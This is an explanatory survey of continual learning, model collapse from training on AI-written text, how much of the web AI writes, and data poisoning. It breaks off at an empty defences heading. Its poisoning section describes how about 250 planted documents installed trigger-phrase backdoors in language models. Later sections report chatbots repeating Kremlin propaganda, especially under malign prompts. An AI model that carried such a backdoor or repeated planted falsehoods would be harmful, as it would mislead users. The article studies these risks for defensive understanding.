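Continual learning usually means that a model keeps learning from documents and experience while people use it, without losing what it already knows. This is a more ambitious goal than updating it occasionally.

Simply training a model on a new document teaches it little. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT found in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) that a small Qwen model correctly answered 32.7 percent of questions about a set of passages when the passages were not in the prompt. Training on the passages raised this only to 33.5 percent. The researchers then had the model write its own study material, such as conclusions that follow from a passage, and used reinforcement learning to favour material that led to better answers after training. Accuracy rose to 47.0 percent. But the model still forgot earlier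 passages as it learned new ones, and testing a single piece of study material took more than half a minute.

Other researchers limit which weights may change. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues used a model that processes each token using only a few slots from a large memory bank. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots it used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. The model's score on older questions fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 percent when they retrained all the weights on the same facts. Developers can't apply this method to an existing model that lacks such a memory bank.

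*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses the model's ability to learn from its prompt. A copy of the model with a worked example or a document in its prompt acts as the teacher, and the model learns to imitate it without seeing that material. Because the teacher is almost the same model, its answers stay close to what the model would have written, so the training disturbs less of the model's other knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues used a frozen copy for a similar purpose.

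These experiments used small models and short sequences of tasks, but a commercial product already uses a narrower kind of learning after release. The company behind the code editor Cursor described in September 2025 how it retrains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It releases new versions several times a day and rewards suggestions that users accept. One new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28 percent more often. This works partly because feedback is immediate and plentiful. When a model helps with a merger, it may take months to learn whether the advice was good, and there may be only one such case to train on.

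### Experience on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that this missing ability matters more than stale facts. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), he wrote that he had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with tasks such as editing transcripts. The models did the work moderately well but did not improve as a human employee would. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has also never played, and argues that no one would learn the instrument this way, however good the notes were.

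A model can use a search engine to find the name of a new prime minister, but much of what an employee learns in six months is never written down. She learns which customers exaggerate, which mistakes she keeps making and what her manager means by "soon". Patel expected it to take until about 2032 for AI to learn any white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a more radical argument in an interview with Patel that September. He said that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will result from their own actions, and so have no goal in the world against which to check themselves. He considers them a dead end and wants systems that learn continually from the consequences of their actions, with no separate training stage.

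Sutton's description fits pretraining better than current models as a whole. When developers reward a model for code that passes its tests, the model learns from the results of its own actions. But that learning normally stops when the developers release the model, so Patel's narrower complaint still applies. Patel disagreed with Sutton's claim that language models are a dead end. He replied that imitating people can be a starting point for learning from experience, much as children learn partly by copying adults.

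Another reply is that models can learn within the prompt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that long prompts may provide much of what people want from learning on the job. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support this. The model learned unfamiliar games without any change to its weights, and it did much better when the software preserved its earlier reasoning. But those games are short compared with a job. An employee who reads and hears 20,000 words a day for 230 days takes in 4.6 million words, or roughly 6 million tokens. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's limit as 922,000 input tokens. A prompt of 900,000 tokens costs $18 each time, or $1.80 if the system has stored it from an earlier request.

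An agent can keep notes and load only the relevant ones. Patel's saxophone example is an objection to this approach. The objection is strongest for skills that people cannot put into words, and weaker for office work, where people write handover notes and manuals because they help. A good test would be to give one copy of a model the same job for six months, with its notes, and compare it with a new copy of the model and with a new employee who started on the same day. If the experienced copy improved much less than the employee, that would support Patel's objection.

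Developers also have reasons not to let a released model keep changing. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages. A safety test applies only to the version tested. Business customers often want a fixed version, and OpenAI offers them "snapshots" so that a model's behaviour stays consistent.

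## Whether training on AI-written text makes models worse

A developer who updates a model with recent web text now also trains it on text that other models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues warned that careless use of such text leads to model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the output of the last and gradually loses variety or accuracy. Marcus had warned about false text in search results, but model collapse could happen even if every sentence on the web were true.

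### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest example of model collapse uses a bell curve rather than a language model. Suppose a program fits a bell curve to the heights of *n* people by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those heights most probable. It then draws *n* artificial heights from the curve, fits a new curve to these alone, and repeats the process.

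The width of the curve depends on its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The program estimates it as

*s*² = (1/*n*) × Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

where *x̄* is the average of the sample. If the program measured distances from the true mean, the expected result would be the true variance, σ². But it measures them from the sample's own average, which is the point that makes the sum of squared distances as small as possible. This lowers the expected result by σ²/*n*, the expected squared error of the sample average:

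expected *s*² = σ² − σ²/*n* = σ² × (*n* − 1)/*n*

With 100 heights, each round keeps 99 percent of the variance on average, so about 37 percent (0.99^100) is left after 100 rounds. An original standard deviation of 7 centimetres would shrink to about 4.2. If the mean stayed the same, the share of people more than 14 centimetres taller than average would fall from about 1 in 44 to about 1 in 2,100. Variance shrinks much more slowly with larger samples. With 10,000 heights, 99 percent is left after 100 rounds.

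Statisticians often estimate variance by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance constant from round to round. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. Each round multiplies it by a random factor, and a fall of 10 percent followed by a rise of 10 percent leaves 99 percent of the original. With 100 heights, a typical run has about 36 percent of its variance left after 100 rounds. The average over many runs stays at the original level only because a few runs end up with very large variances.

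### Why rare cases go first

The bell curve narrows because each sample is finite. Shumailov and colleagues call the resulting error statistical approximation error and consider it the main cause of collapse. They name two other causes. Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data; a single bell curve, for example, cannot represent data with two separate peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best fit even with unlimited data.

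A finite sample is most likely to miss rare cases. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 recipes, then writes 1,000 new ones in the same proportions for the next model. A dish that makes up 1 percent of the original recipes has a 1 in 23,000 chance of being left out (0.99^1000), while a dish that appears only once has a 37 percent chance (0.999^1000). If the next model learns only from the new recipes, it cannot recover a missing dish.

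If this continues long enough, only one dish remains. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) that this would take extremely long with realistic amounts of data. The expected number of rounds is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original data. They conclude that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing any collapse.

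That result is reassuring about total collapse, but rare cases can still disappear quickly. An item that appears only once in the dataset has a 37 percent chance of vanishing in the first round, however large the dataset is. The calculation also leaves out the other two kinds of error, which real networks make.

### Nine generations of a small model

Shumailov and colleagues tested language models using OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, which was very small even by 2024 standards. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They gave the model each passage of 64 tokens and had it write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process up to generation nine.

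Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. In one version of the experiment, later generations trained for five passes through the data with no original text. The paper describes the resulting decline in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is ambiguous. Even if it means a rise of 28 points, the perplexity would be about 62, still much better than before fine-tuning. In another version, each generation trained for ten passes on data that included 10 percent of the original text. The damage was minor, but because the number of passes also changed, the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of keeping original text.

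The decline is easier to see in the models' continuations of a passage about the builders of medieval church towers. Generation 0 wrote a muddled account of revival architecture, generation 5 produced a list of languages, and generation 9 wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. Later generations produced more text that the original model would have been very likely to write, but also some that it would almost never have written.

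Repetition was common, so the researchers tried penalising it. This made the results worse, with perplexity about twice as high as in the original experiment.

The models generated text with beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. This probably contributed to the loss of variety, because ordinary sampling would have left more room for unlikely words. The more important limitation is that most or all of the old text was thrown away after each generation.

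### Adding new text instead of replacing the old

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the old text is kept. The researchers trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories containing 470 million tokens. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size. In one series, the researchers replaced the previous data with the new dataset, and in the other they added it to all the earlier data.

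When new text replaced old, the models' loss on real stories rose with each generation. By the eighth, a model with 125 million weights was writing phrases such as "how much she lovedk". When new text was added to the old instead, the loss stayed the same or fell. Part of this advantage could have come from the extra data, so the researchers also tried replacing the old text with larger and larger amounts of new text. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

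A simple mathematical model explains the difference. Each generation fits a linear rule with *d* weights to *T* examples, then uses the rule to label examples for the next generation, with random noise of variance σ² added. If each generation replaces the data, the expected test error of generation *n* is

σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

If the data accumulate, it is

σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

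The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, because the data from generation *i* make up only 1/*i* of the total when they are added. Their noise shifts the fitted rule 1/*i* as much, so it adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. If fully synthetic data replace the old data but grow at the same rate, the terms are 1/*i* instead, and their sum grows without limit.

The table gives the test error as a multiple of the first generation's.

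| Generation | Data replaced | Replaced by a growing amount | Data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.645 |

By generation 100, only 1 percent of the accumulated data is original, but the error has risen by less than two thirds. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) supports the conclusion that keeping all the original and synthetic data avoids collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) finds that this also holds for maximum likelihood under standard assumptions, but constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

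Models can lose information even when their error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained a series of networks to generate pictures of faces. When data accumulated, the error rose slowly instead of levelling off. The faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear. Average error can hide such losses because few test pictures contain those details.

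### How a small synthetic share can set a floor

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached a more worrying result in *Strong Model Collapse*. They studied a single model rather than a long series of generations, and asked whether it keeps improving as its training set grows if a fixed share of that set is synthetic.

In their simplest case, real examples follow one linear rule and synthetic examples follow a slightly wrong one. If *n* is the total number of examples, *d* the number of weights, σ² the noise and *p* the synthetic share, the test error is approximately

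σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

where *c*² measures how far the synthetic rule is from the real one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error can never fall below *p*²*c*². Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and say that a synthetic share of 1 percent can be enough to cause it. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites their result with a figure of 0.1 percent.

The floor depends on the square of the share, so these percentages are less alarming than they sound. The table gives the approximate error when *d* is 100 and σ² and *c*² are both 1.

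| Examples | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 0.010001 |

If 1 percent of the training examples are synthetic, the effect on error is almost zero with 10,000 examples. With 100 million, the error is still tiny, but about a hundred times larger than it would be without the synthetic examples. The result is therefore more a warning about wasted data than about models getting worse from year to year.

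The floor also depends on *c*². Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from the real one, so human-written text that follows the wrong rule would create the same floor. If AI-written text matched the real distribution exactly, *c*² would be 0 and the floor would disappear.

The two groups disagree largely because they make different assumptions about error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that synthetic data are wrong only because each generation of models learned from a finite, noisy sample, and larger samples reduce that error. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a mismatch between synthetic and real data that more data does not reduce, such as a persistent bias in the model that wrote the text. Both groups can be right, because Gerstgrasser's group asks whether errors build up without limit, while Dohmatob's asks whether they prevent further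 improvement.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on a mixture of simple stories and imitations written by another GPT-2 model. With moderate amounts of imitation, the models improved more slowly as the data grew. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment did not show this. When they trained models only on imitations, larger models did better than smaller ones until the data exceeded about 30 billion tokens, and worse after that.

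Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the error floor unless the weight is close to zero. So in the linear case, a developer with plenty of real data should discard the mismatched synthetic data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds the same kind of floor with stochastic gradient descent, a training method closer to the one developers use for language models. The paper also assumes a fixed synthetic share and a lasting mismatch.

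### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Researchers also disagree because they use the same word for different things. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Depending on the paper, a model has collapsed if

- its error rises catastrophically;
- its error rises at all;
- error grows without limit over the generations;
- variety shrinks towards zero;
- extra data improves the model more slowly than real data would;
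- whole groups of cases vanish or blur together;
- rare cases vanish;
- the model produces things that have no counterpart in the real data.

In one experiment, researchers repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture of real and synthetic faces. The generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

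Schaeffer and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in the work on OPT-125m. In an earlier version of that experiment, perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. The error stayed bounded, but the later models did produce text unlike anything in the original data. The theorem about bell curves has yet another meaning. Under it, the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit because the mean wanders, not because the curve narrows.

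Schaeffer and co-author Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the reply by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so they are not neutral. But the ambiguity they describe is real, and it remained unresolved at the end of 2025, when *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) noted that the field still had no general definition.

### Which assumptions fit real training

The least realistic assumption is that developers throw away all earlier text. That text stays on the web after a model is trained, and developers already have copies from before ChatGPT. Their datasets have also grown. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Developers who update a model have another reason to keep using old text, because it limits catastrophic forgetting.

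Accumulation is closer to reality, but no developer trains on everything ever published. A more realistic version trains each model on a sample of the accumulated text. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error seems to level off in this case too, though as of early 2025 nobody had proved that it must.

The accumulation experiments are in some ways harsher than real training conditions. They add no new human text after the first generation and filter nothing out, whereas people still write for the web and developers discard much of what they collect. People also choose which AI answers to publish and often edit them, so the AI-written text on the web isn't a random sample of what models write.

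The linear formula with a fixed synthetic share describes a different part of real training. Some AI-written text will get through any filter, and some of it will be biased in ways that adding more text does not correct. But the mismatch probably changes as models improve, and nobody has measured *c*² for the web as a whole.

Most of the mathematical work is also about a single chain of models, each learning from the one before. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) objects that thousands of models learn from the same web and add to it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses such a network and finds that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, provided the other model learned only from stable sources. A model collapses if it learns from unstable sources, directly or through other models.

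Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic decline is unlikely but that models will lose some rare cases and variety, though they do not predict how much. They did not test any released models, so their conclusion depends on their judgement of which experiments resemble real training.

### How much of the web AI has written

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24 percent of pages with enough text to analyse contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022. Since January 2025 it has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

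*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI writing on only 10 percent of English-language pages collected in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the figure at 33 percent for pages that Common Crawl marks as purely English. Both studies found that AI writing is much more common on commercial sites.

| Percentage of pages | Visokay and colleagues, all languages | Bestvater and colleagues, English |
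|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5 | 9.4 |
| .org | 14.6 | 4.6 |
| .edu | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| .gov | 5.8 | 0.8 |

(The figures in the first column are for August 2026, and those in the second are averages for the first half of the year.)

Part of the gap comes from which pages the studies counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login pages and menus, which made up about 42 percent of the archive. Even if none of those pages contained AI writing, leaving them out would raise a share of 10 percent to only about 17 percent. The studies also differ in how they correct for the detector's mistakes and perhaps in how much AI editing they count as AI writing. Anyone who quotes a single figure for the share of the web written by AI should therefore say which pages it covers.

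Both studies used Open Pangram, a free program that looks for patterns of wording typical of language models. People must have written nearly all pages from before ChatGPT, but the program flagged about 1 percent of them. According to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, it agreed with a commercial version from the same company on 96 percent of pages. Both programs classify most pages as human, so they would often agree by chance. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.61.

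If a detector catches a share *s* of AI-written pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, the true share is

(share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose a detector flags 10 percent of pages, catches 90 percent of AI writing and wrongly flags 1 percent of human writing. The true share of AI-written pages is then (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or 10.1 percent, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If the detector caught only half of the AI writing, the true share would be 18.4 percent. Visokay and colleagues therefore estimated error rates separately for different kinds of page. They used a second detector, Binoculars, only on English pages, because it caught 15 percent of AI writing in a test with other languages.

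AI writing makes up a much larger share of newly published text than of the web as a whole. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10 to 15 percent of pages in their samples carried a date. Graphite, a marketing company, studied only articles. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Graphite found AI-written articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024 and had stayed at about half since then. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports that Graphite repeated the study in early 2026 with three detectors and again got about 50 percent.

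Graphite's original detector wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of human articles and missed 0.6 percent of AI ones, according to Briefly's *The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds*. These errors matter little when half the articles are AI-written, but if only one in ten were, more than a quarter of the flagged articles would be human. Graphite measured the low miss rate on articles it had generated itself with GPT-4o, so the detector may miss a larger share of text that other models wrote or that people have edited.

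Even the higher estimates are far below a forecast that Axios attributes to a 2022 Europol report, that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026. The share in training data may also differ from these estimates, because it depends on which pages a developer collects. Visokay and colleagues found AI writing on 27.5 percent of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and on 11.6 percent of pages from the most connected ones. A developer who prefers well-known sources would therefore collect less AI writing, while one who wants text from the past year would collect more.

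AI-written text has already had a measurable effect on the web's style. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as common since 2023 on pages published after ChatGPT's release, and that sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled. Sentences in this style may be accurate, but a model trained on many of them will probably write more like earlier models and less like people.

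### Filtering and provenance

A developer can reduce the share of AI-written text with an imperfect detector. Suppose that 24 percent of the collected pages are AI-written and a filter removes 90 percent of these, along with 1 percent of the human pages. AI-written pages then make up about 3 percent of what remains. In the linear formula, the error floor would fall to about a sixtieth of its previous level if the remaining AI-written pages were no worse than the ones removed. They may be worse, because the text that gets past a detector is not a random sample.

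Myakala and Namburi (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a way to estimate how much of a text collection is AI-written without knowing which model wrote it. Their score combines the variety of words, the frequency of rare phrases and how much the text's perplexity varies across several models. In a small fine-tuning test, AI-written text did not reduce accuracy, so they could not show that removing it helped. They did find that removing too much is risky, because a filter that discards more text than is contaminated also discards good text.

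The risk of removing human text by mistake is greatest for the rare cases that a developer most wants to keep. A detector can misclassify text in an unusual dialect or a formal style as AI-written, and removing that text would reduce variety, just as model collapse does. A filter based on accuracy and usefulness would also keep good AI-written text and remove bad human text.

Recording a text's provenance, or where it came from, avoids some of this guesswork. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies that build and run models could share information about what their models have written. They also see an advantage for companies that collected web text before AI writing was common. But models can't learn about later events from text written before 2022, and labeling a text "AI-written" doesn't show whether it is correct.

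### Synthetic data by design

Some models are deliberately trained on AI-written text. In two of the experiments on collapse, the stories used as real data were AI-written. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, and a model called Mixtral wrote the stories that Dohmatob and colleagues used. Gerstgrasser and colleagues chose TinyStories because even models with fewer than 10 million weights can learn to write simple, coherent English from it. Those models learned from text written by much stronger ones, and their output became worse only when they were trained repeatedly on text from copies of themselves.

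A model can also improve by training on its own output if something other than the model selects the best of it. Suppose a model solves 30 percent of a set of mathematics problems. If it trains on all its solutions, 70 percent of the new data is wrong, but if a program first discards the solutions with wrong answers, nearly all the remaining data is right. The program adds information the model did not have about which of its answers were correct.

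Two results discussed earlier show this kind of improvement in small models. In 2025, Zweiger and colleagues taught a model to write its own study material, and it learned more from that material than from the original passages alone. In 2026, *Found in Conversation* trained models on their own answers to instructions given in full, which made them better at handling instructions given in parts.

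Neither result shows that a developer can fill a pretraining dataset with AI-written text, because in both cases the researchers chose the text for a particular purpose and tested whether it helped. Nobody does this for a random web page. Selection can also reduce variety. If a model never solves a certain kind of problem, a filter that keeps only correct solutions leaves that kind out of the new data. Unless the developer adds such problems from another source, the next model may be better on average but no better, or even worse, at the hardest problems.

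### Whether any released model has got worse

None of the model collapse studies above shows that a released model got worse because its developers trained it on AI-written text. The studies use equations or small models trained for the purpose. Visokay and colleagues measured what is on the web, but not how it affects models trained on it.

The general trend shows no sign of a collapse in knowledge. The best score on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test rose steeply between November 2025 and September 2026, while the share of AI-written pages kept growing. But developers were also improving many other things, so the models might have done even better with cleaner data. A test of average knowledge could also miss a loss of rare facts or unusual ways of writing.

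A direct test would train two otherwise identical models on the same recent web text, except that one model's data would have its AI-written pages replaced with human-written pages on the same subjects. It would then compare the models' average accuracy, their scores on rare facts and the variety of their writing. Outsiders cannot run this test on a commercial model, because companies do not publish their training data. If a new model were worse than its predecessor, they would also struggle to tell whether the cause was AI-written text or a change in post-training.

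## What false and low-quality text does to a model

Text written by people can harm a model too. A filter that removed only AI-written pages might well let through a hoax like bixonimania, an invented eye disease.

Only further training can remove a falsehood from a model's weights, whereas a falsehood fetched by a search tool stops being a problem once the tool stops returning the page.

### Medical misinformation in the training data

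In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated contamination during training by adding AI-generated medical falsehoods to the Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001 percent of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm from the model's answers.

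Standard tests did not detect the damage. According to the technology site TechSpot, the corrupted models did about as well as uncorrupted ones on five medical benchmarks. Learning falsehoods about a few topics probably has little effect on a model's average score over many exam questions. Rewording the prompts and further training on instructions did not repair the models.

The researchers must have gotten this result from models they could train themselves. NYU Langone's summary lists GPT-4 among the affected models, but only OpenAI controls GPT-4's pretraining data. Developers of leading models use far more data and much more post-training than a simulation like this one.

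### A constant number of planted documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of planted documents can matter more than their share of the training data. Measuring contamination by share makes large models look hard to corrupt, because even 0.001 percent of a 15-trillion-token dataset like Llama 3's is 150 million tokens. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

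Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, which in this case was producing gibberish. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016 percent for one with 13 billion.

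Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution. Another likely reason is that nothing in the clean text contradicts the planted documents, because the phrase appears nowhere else. But thousands of accurate pages contradict a lie about a common vaccine, and a larger dataset contains more of them. So 250 documents would probably not change what a model states about that vaccine, though they might be enough for a disease that nobody else has written about. Souly and colleagues did not test whether planted documents can teach a model false facts.

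The result also held for a second behaviour, switching from English to German, and for fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion weights, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

But these models are much smaller than the largest ones, and Llama 3's training data was about 58 times as large as the biggest dataset in the study. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Planting more complex behaviours may take more poisoned documents.

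### "Brain rot"

Text can harm a model without being false. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four small, already post-trained models on posts from Twitter, now X. The largest model had eight billion weights, and the main dataset had about 1.2 million tokens.

The researchers defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while the comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. Under the second, a language model sorted the posts by quality and counted clickbait and conspiracy theories as junk. After training on these posts, the models went through another short round of post-training.

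The table shows the percentage of ARC-Challenge questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions, unrelated to ARC Prize's games.

| Share of junk | Junk defined as short and popular | Junk defined by quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.2 | 67.7 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 77.3 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 77.6 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| No training on posts | 77.2 | 77.2 |

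In the first version, even the comparison posts lowered the model's score by 5 points, and junk lowered it by another 15. In the second version, the damage disappeared once a fifth of the posts were of better quality. This is reassuring because no developer updates a model on clickbait alone.

Most of the errors came from answering without writing out any reasoning. Training on very short posts could easily teach this habit, but length is not the whole explanation. Junk lowered the score by 10.0 points compared with the control posts when the researchers selected posts by length alone, and by 16.6 points when they selected by popularity alone.

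The damage was hard to undo. Training on 50,000 examples of instructions and answers narrowed the gap between the model's score and its original score only from 20 points to 17.3. Feedback from a stronger model reduced skipped reasoning to about its original level, but the stronger model may have supplied some of the reasoning itself.

This experiment is even further from normal training than the other two because the models trained only on a small, narrow dataset, without the old text that developers mix in to limit forgetting. Xing and colleagues say their findings apply only to Twitter data and the models they tested.

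### The Pravda network

The best-known case of false text reaching chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the NewsGuard audit *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). NewsGuard believes the sites are aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

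The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5 percent of their answers, debunked them in 48.2 percent and gave no clear verdict in the rest.

A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), academics at Manchester, Bern and King's College London, got a much lower figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from each of two cities. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

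The difference arises partly because the two teams used different prompts. NewsGuard tests each claim with an "innocent" prompt that asks whether it is true, a "leading" prompt that assumes it is, and a "malign" prompt that asks for help spreading it. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral yes-or-no questions. If chatbots repeated a claim in 10 percent of answers to innocent prompts, 30 percent to leading ones and 60 percent to malign ones, NewsGuard would report the average, 33 percent, even though someone who simply asked whether the claim was true would get a false answer only 10 percent of the time.

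The teams also tested different chatbots and claims. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including six that the academics did not test, and only five of the academics' 13 questions came from NewsGuard. Three of the 13 were about claims that major news outlets had already debunked.

Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. NewsGuard had a separate category for debunked claims, but it did not publish its full set of prompts or its rules for sorting answers, so outsiders cannot check the accusation. The academic figure is based on only 13 questions, so one or two unusual ones could change it considerably.

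### Too few good sources

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. When only Pravda sites have covered a claim, a search for it will return those sites. The chatbots cited no Pravda sites when asked about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. All 34 citations came in answers to narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

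This explains the citations better than it explains the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited a Pravda site. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 citations, mostly in answers that cast doubt on the claim. Gemini's errors may have come from its training data, from other websites or from guessing, and neither audit's results are enough to determine which. Repeating the questions with search switched off would help narrow down the cause.

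Deliberate flooding can also fill data voids without aiming at them, simply because the network publishes millions of articles. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda translates almost everything. That is evidence about the network's intentions, but a chatbot may give the same answer whether or not the network meant to fill a void.

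### Audits from 2026

The network has kept growing. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, count nearly 300 active sites and 6.3 million articles in 2025. In late April 2026 they tested the free version of Claude, which had repeated the fewest falsehoods in each of NewsGuard's seven previous audits since March 2025. In three of 20 answers to innocent and leading prompts, it repeated pro-Kremlin claims and cited Russian state media or Pravda sites. It also repeated pro-Kremlin claims in two of ten answers to malign prompts. In total, five of 30 answers were false, compared with three of 45 in May 2025, but with so few prompts the rise could be due to chance.

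The broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard ran a larger test in July. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six popular chatbots debunked about three quarters of recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The test used 30 questions, half neutral and half leading, and no malign prompts. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

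The chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search engines. A search engine counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most claims, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

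The claims, chatbots and prompts changed from one audit to the next, so these results do not establish a trend. They do suggest that the 5 percent figure is too low for recent, little-known claims, and that the most popular chatbots usually reject propaganda when people ask about it in good faith.

### Defences and their limits

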